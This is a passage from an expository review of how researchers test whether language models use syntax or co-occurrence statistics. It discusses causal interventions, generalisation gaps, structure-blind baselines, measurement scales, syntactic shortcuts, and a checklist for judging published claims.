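A swap would also succeed on a lookup learner that had stored "dog barks" and "dogs bark", because replacing its activity for "dog" with its activity for "dogs" would change the verb. The experimenter therefore has to vary the words to show that a component handles number in general.

Yao and colleagues report that their set of 18 neurons also works for new subjects and verbs, though it fails in some sentences with an added adverb. Its success with new words would be surprising if the model stored each pair separately, because so few neurons could not easily store many pairs.

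Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, tested a different rule. After "The man knows who the teacher liked", the sentence can end, because "who" is already the object of "liked". After "The man knows that the teacher liked", it needs an object, such as "her". In Pythia 1B, a few attention heads in the middle layers affected this choice in all seven constructions they tested, and the results held across two sets of sentences that had no words in common.

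They found no such shared mechanism for "any" and "ever", which need a negative or something similar. They also tried a method that learns from training examples where to intervene. Its results changed considerably with new vocabulary, so trained interventions can overfit, much as probes can.

Researchers can also find the units that respond most to grammatical errors and switch them off. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, did this for 67 kinds of grammatical contrast in seven models. For each contrast, they picked the 1% of units whose activity differed most between correct and incorrect sentences. Switching these off lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. But the effect varied by model, from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma.

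Different types of agreement, such as "these books" and "the books are", shared 15–23% of these units. To check that the units weren't just responding to unusual words, the researchers replaced nouns or verbs in correct sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded most to these replacements overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the agreement units mainly respond to syntax, but 13% is close to the 15% overlap between some types of agreement, so many of the units may respond to both grammar and word choice.

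Comparing languages varies the words even more. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) swapped the activity of attention heads in multilingual models across 29 languages. In languages whose verbs change with the subject, similar heads tended to affect the verb ending. English resembled these languages more in the third person singular, where its verbs do change ("she walks"). This makes it unlikely that the models keep a separate store of word pairs for each language. However, the prompts explicitly asked the models to conjugate a verb with a pronoun as its subject, so the models may have handled them differently from ordinary sentences.

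A component that handles agreement regardless of the words should meet several conditions:

- Activity from a sentence with entirely different words should still change the verb form. Moving the plural information from "the theories near the onion" into "the doctor near the river" should make "smile" more likely than "smiles".
- The effect should be about as strong in nonce sentences, and for noun-verb pairs that never occur in the training text, as in ordinary sentences.
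- The swap should change the form of the verb but not the choice of verb. "Treats" may become "treat", but "thanks" shouldn't become more likely than "treats".
- Removing the component should harm agreement for familiar and unfamiliar pairs alike.

The first condition resembles a control in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), where the activity comes from a prompt that follows the same rule but uses different tokens. Any effect that remains must come from information that doesn't depend on the particular tokens. Li and Webb used a similar idea in their flip-rate intervention when they averaged activity over 1,000 items.

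The second condition is the most important for unusual combinations, but the main experiments in these studies didn't test it. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used Gulordava and colleagues' original English sentences but left out the nonce versions. Pythia would be a good model for this test because its training text is public and Merrill and colleagues have indexed it. A researcher could select noun-verb pairs that never occur in that text, swap the activity of Yao and colleagues' 18 neurons and attention head, and compare the effect with the effect for common pairs.

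## Judging what a generalisation gap shows

Interventions need access to a model's internals and a lot of work, so many published claims about how models handle language rest on scores alone. Nuyts and colleagues, for instance, state in their abstract that performance drops substantially on unusual captions, "showing that current models rely on correlations in the training data". Written out, the argument is:

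1. The model's performance falls on unseen combinations.
2. The performance of a model that used syntax would not fall.
3. Therefore, the model relied on co-occurrence.

The first premise is easy to check with a good test set, but the second is doubtful. Even if both are true, they only show that the model didn't use syntax. To conclude that it used co-occurrence statistics, we also have to assume that they are the only alternative.

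### People who know the grammar also do worse

The second premise is true of a perfect rule learner, but not of a noisy one, which makes more errors when the unseen combinations contain rarer words. It isn't true of people either, and nobody concludes from their errors that they can't identify a subject. Italian speakers were less accurate on nonce sentences, and *Ensemble Kalman filter for uncertainty in human language comprehension* (2025) describes earlier findings that people make more errors and respond more slowly when grammar conflicts with plausibility, as in a sentence about a man biting a dog.

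In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) widened the gap in some models without changing the models. They asked seven models yes-or-no questions about plausible sentences, such as "The bartender blended the cocktail", and implausible ones, such as "The cocktail blended the bartender". In the single task, the models only had to read the sentence and answer. In the dual task, the researchers mixed sums in with the words ("The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender"), and the models had to solve the sums too. In a third condition, the sums were there but the models could ignore them.

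For GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, the gap between plausible and implausible sentences was generally larger in the dual task than in the other two conditions. Emura and Sugawara had excluded any construction that a model got right less than 80% of the time in the single task, so the models could understand these sentences. Emura and Sugawara suggest that models, like people, rely on plausibility when their resources are limited. The other four models did about as badly when they could ignore the sums as when they had to solve them, so the garbled text alone may have been enough to lower their accuracy.

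The models can fairly be said to have relied on plausibility in the dual task, which is all the usual argument concludes. But researchers often go further and say that a model can't use syntax, which doesn't follow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws a distinction that goes back to Chomsky, between competence, which is an underlying capacity, and performance, which is how that capacity shows itself on a particular occasion. A single test, passed or failed, doesn't prove whether a model has the capacity.

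### Other causes of a gap

A gap can have many causes besides reliance on co-occurrence:

| Cause | Why the score falls | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rarer words | The model has learned less about each word | Test the same words in familiar combinations |
| Odd tokenisation | Rare words often consist of several tokens | Match the number of tokens |
| Noisy labels | Some answers in the key are wrong | Have people take the test |
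| Longer items | There are more places to make a mistake | Match the length |
| Ambiguous items | A second reading makes another answer acceptable | Drop items on which readers disagree |
| Weak output layer | The encoder has the information, but a later part loses it | Keep the encoder and change the output layer |
| Expecting errors | An odd sentence may be a slip | Ask for the literal meaning |

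The effect of wrong labels is easy to underestimate. Suppose a model gives the right answer 95% of the time on a two-choice test, but 10% of the answers in the key are wrong. It will score 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%, so the wrong labels alone produce a gap of nine points. A weaker model that is right 70% of the time would lose only four points. Wei and colleagues checked their labels by having one of their team take the test on 154 of their nonce sentences. That person got all but one right, so wrong labels can't explain most of BERT's 16.8% error rate on the nonce sentences. They also used only verbs whose singular and plural forms were each a single token, because BERT can't score longer forms in this kind of test.

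Ambiguity probably explains part of the largest drop that Gulordava and colleagues found, from 94.7% to 80.8% in Hebrew. They inspected the sentences and noticed that a few common constructions had several possible readings, some of which allowed the form counted as wrong.

Nuyts and colleagues' results show how much the output layer can affect a generalisation gap. They connected the same small GPT-2, without training it further, to four layout predictors. Label F1 fell by 0.138 with an older recurrent predictor, 0.126 with a larger version of it, 0.112 with a predictor that places one object at a time, and 0.094 with the one they used for their main comparisons. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since scores varied between training runs. But the language model was identical in all four systems, so it can't explain why the largest gap was almost 50% larger than the smallest.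 Results can also depend on where researchers look for information. Denning and colleagues found little evidence of role information in the sentence representations they examined, but some attention heads captured roles reliably.

The last cause in the table can affect even a reader with perfect grammar. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) uses a standard formula for working out what someone meant, m, from what they said, u:

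P(m | u) ∝ P(u | m) × P(m)

The sentence "the nurse gave the pill the patient" literally means that the pill received the patient. Suppose people intend that meaning once for every million times they intend the ordinary one, that the patient received the pill, and that they accidentally drop "to" in one sentence in a thousand. The ordinary meaning is then 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000 times more probable, and a sensible reader will choose it.

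The same reasoning usually supports the literal reading of "the patient treats the doctor", because swapping two nouns is a much rarer slip. If patients treat doctors a thousandth as often as doctors treat patients, and writers swap the nouns once in 100,000 sentences, the literal meaning is 100 times more probable than a swap. This explanation predicts that misreadings will be most common where a small slip would explain an implausible sentence. Emura and Sugawara's models tended to misread implausible sentences whose meaning depended on short words like "by", "to" and "for". But a model that neglected short words would make the same errors.

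A generalisation gap may also arise because the model saw too few examples of a construction. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) examined nine BLiMP tests on which an ordinary GPT-2 scored below chance. When artificial sentences aimed at the relevant construction made up 1% of the pre-training text, accuracy rose substantially on eight of the tests, by up to 48.5 percentage points. The model's design was therefore not the main obstacle on those eight. But extra examples help many kinds of learner, so the improvement doesn't show whether the model learned a rule.

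### Why the absence of a gap doesn't prove syntax

Conversely, a model that does as well on unseen combinations as on familiar ones may not be using syntax. Leakage may explain its scores, since pretrained models scored much lower when Sun and colleagues replaced familiar words with invented ones. The model may also generalise from similar words, treating "patient" like "nurse". And many items don't require word order, as Mahowald and colleagues found when they showed people clauses with the nouns in random order.

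Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, tested whether systems without syntax could pass a test meant to detect it. In the original experiment, Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen trained LSTMs a little further on one type of sentence, such as "The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers". They measured how much more probable other sentences had become. Sentences of the same type gained more than sentences of other types, even though they shared few words with the sentences used in the further training. The researchers concluded that the networks represented the structure of the sentences.

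Kodner and Gupta repeated the test with a model based on counts of up to four words in a row, and with LSTMs whose extra training sentences they had scrambled. In both cases, for six of the seven sentence types, extra training on a type helped sentences of that type more than others. Word sequences like "that the" are more common in some types than in others, which helps the count-based model. The nouns and verbs within a type also resembled each other, because every sentence had to make sense. The original LSTMs showed larger effects than either baseline, so they may have learned something more. But the test had no standard for how large an effect had to be to count as evidence of syntax.

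A gap can also be absent because the score leaves out the hard cases. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026) criticises an evaluation that considered only the 25 most frequent strings of each artificial language. In one language, each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. The network did poorly on longer strings, and tended to end them earlier and earlier as the number of As grew. A rival model had learned the pattern perfectly, but the original score made the two look similar. The gap is also near zero if a model does badly everywhere, as the co-occurrence model HAL did in the test about preserving a pepper.

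Success on new combinations can also be narrow. Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a network on many small artificial languages, in which some words stood for coloured discs and others for operations such as repeating a disc three times. In each new language, one disc word appeared only by itself in the examples, and the network had to combine it with the operations. They reported that the network did this as well as people did. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) found that the network struggled with operations only slightly different from those in its training and was inconsistent even on many problems like those it was trained on.

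Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that perfect scores would not have settled the question. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out in 1988 that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", and they asked why the two abilities go together. If a language had only four sentences, a program could store them all as a list and make no mistakes, but the list wouldn't explain why the program could handle both sentences instead of just one.

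All four combinations of result and mechanism have real examples:

| | Syntax, or a general rule | Co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Italian speakers fell from 94.5% to 88.4% on Gulordava and colleagues' nonce sentences | Li and Webb's small-vocabulary models failed on reversed roles after training in which every word had a fixed role |
| No gap | Li and Webb's large-vocabulary models did well on reversed roles after the same kind of training | Kodner and Gupta's count-based model passed a test meant to detect syntax |

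The last case differs slightly from the others because Kodner and Gupta measured whether an effect carried over to new sentences, rather than the gap between two scores. But researchers had also treated a pass on that test as evidence of syntax.

### Comparing the gap with a baseline's

A structure-blind baseline helps to separate reliance on co-occurrence from a test set that is simply harder. Suppose a model falls from 95% on the in-distribution test set to 85% on the unseen-combination test set, while a baseline that receives shuffled words falls from 70% to 60%. The *difference between gaps* is the model's gap minus the baseline's:

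(95 − 85) − (70 − 60) = 0 percentage points

If the unseen items are harder for some reason that affects both systems equally, the subtraction removes that effect. Measured in percentage points, the difference here is zero, which suggests that the model had no special difficulty with unseen combinations. That conclusion depends on the choice of measure. Another common one is the odds of a correct answer, p / (1 − p). The model's odds fall from 95/5 = 19 to 85/15 = 5.7, and the baseline's from 70/30 = 2.3 to 60/40 = 1.5. If guessing would score 50%, we could also compare what share of its advantage over guessing each system lost.

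| Measure | Model | Baseline | Which fell more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| Factor by which the odds shrank | 3.4 | 1.6 | The model |
| Share of the advantage over guessing lost | 22% | 50% | The baseline |

The right measure depends on how the systems produce their answers. Odds make sense if each clue multiplies the odds of one answer, as in the earlier example of a singular subject competing with a common plural verb. The advantage over guessing makes sense if a system either has the information to answer correctly or picks at random. We rarely know which description is closer, so a conclusion that holds on only one measure is weak. If the model's score fell while the baseline's stayed the same or rose, the model would have fallen more than the baseline on all three measures.

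In published results too, how the gaps compare depends on whether they are measured in points or in odds. On the Italian sentences, people lost 6.1 points, the LSTM 6.6 and the model based on five-word counts 11.1. The order reverses in odds, which shrank by a factor of 2.3 for people, 2.0 for the LSTM and 1.6 for the count-based model. In Wei and colleagues' natural sentences, BERT lost 5.5 points on unseen pairs and the lookup baseline lost 27.1, but their odds shrank by factors of 2.8 and 3.4.

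Emura and Sugawara based their main analysis of the models on a difference between gaps, and they also ran a small version of the experiment with people. In that version, the gap between plausible and implausible sentences grew from 2.5 points in the single task to 6.4 in the dual task. But the odds shrank by a factor of about 1.7 in the single task and 1.5 in the dual task, so the gap didn't grow on that scale. The experiment also had usable data from only 14 people, too few to settle the question.

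A difference between gaps is also less precise than it looks, because it combines the sampling errors of four scores. If each score in the invented example came from 200 separate items, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points. The result of zero would then be compatible with the model's score having fallen much more or much less than the baseline's.

Even a precise difference is strong evidence only if it is much more likely under one explanation than under the other. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

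new odds = old odds × P(result | co-occurrence) / P(result | syntax)

Suppose that 80% of models relying on co-occurrence would show a gap of about 10 points, and that 60% of models using syntax would too, because they misjudge rare words. The gap is then only 1.3 times as likely if a model relies on co-occurrence as if it uses syntax, so someone who started out undecided should become 57% confident that it relies on co-occurrence. Now suppose the model scores well below chance on sentences with reversed roles. If 60% of models relying on co-occurrence would do this but only 2% of models using syntax would, the ratio is 30, and someone who started out undecided should become 97% confident.

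The same reasoning can favour syntax. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) notes that Gulordava and colleagues' networks did worse on nonce sentences, but by less than one would expect if they had relied only on meaning or frequent word sequences. The size of the drop is therefore evidence that the networks did not rely on those cues alone. It is much weaker evidence against their using a mixture of cues or generalising from similar words.

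### When syntax is the shortcut

A model can rely on a shortcut without neglecting syntax, contrary to another assumption of the usual argument. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied shortcuts based on sentence patterns. If geography questions often have the same sequence of adverbs, verbs and nouns, a model may learn to associate that sequence with geography. It may then answer "France" even when the question is the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern as "Where is Paris located?".

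To test this, they further trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact, such as a person's occupation or a work's genre, had its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models on each fact with its usual pattern and with a pattern from another subject domain, and also varied the wording. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model after instruction training, with simplified examples of the wording.

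| Wording | Example | Usual pattern (%) | Pattern from another domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Where is Paris located? | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 93 | 56 |
| Random words of the same type | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 84 | 50 |

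Accuracy fell by more than half when a familiar fact appeared in another domain's pattern. But replacing words with their antonyms within the usual pattern made almost no difference, so the model relied little on the sentence's meaning. The smaller models behaved similarly, although they were worse at paraphrases.

The model whose score dropped from 94% to 40% had learned a co-occurrence between sentence patterns and subjects. Its output depended on grammatical arrangement, and this dependence persisted when words were replaced with synonyms, so the model was using syntax in a way that made its answers worse. The usual argument would wrongly attribute the drop to reliance on which words occur together and conclude that the model needed to use syntax more.

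The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence for this interpretation. First, the random-word prompts keep the sequence of word types, but accuracy on them was only 13%, so the model must also have relied on some of the wording. Second, Shaib and colleagues deliberately made the training sentences neutral, along the lines of "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". This left the sentence pattern as one of the few clues to which fact the model should supply, so it was reasonable for the model to use it.

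Shaib and colleagues' tests of models they had not trained are harder to interpret. When judging the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2 7B scored 85% on synonym versions of its "in-domain" patterns and 48% on the others, and GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. But they counted a pattern as in-domain if the model had answered correctly with the original wording. A model that succeeds with one wording will probably succeed with a close synonym, so some of the difference comes from how they sorted the patterns. They also acknowledge that they can't confirm whether GPT-4o was trained on this data.

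### A checklist for published claims

The list below applies both to claims that a model relied on co-occurrence and to claims that it used syntax. A rejected claim is one that the evidence doesn't support, though it could still be true.

Accept the claim if:

- the researchers searched the training text and confirmed that the combinations were absent;
- the two test sets match in word frequency, tokenisation, length and plausibility, and people agree on the answers;
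- the model differs from a structure-blind baseline by more than the margin of error, whichever reasonable scale is used;
- the pattern of errors, or an intervention, fits one explanation much better than the others.

Treat it as weaker if:

- nobody outside the developer can search the training text;
- the result comes from a single prompt format, output layer or training run;
- the verdict changes between percentage points and odds;
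- similarity between words would predict the same answers.

Reject it if:

- the supposedly unseen combinations occur in the training text;
- a structure-blind baseline passes the test that is meant to prove syntax;
- the claim is that a model failed to use syntax, but the correct answers don't depend on word order or grammar;
- the gap disappears when the test sets match.
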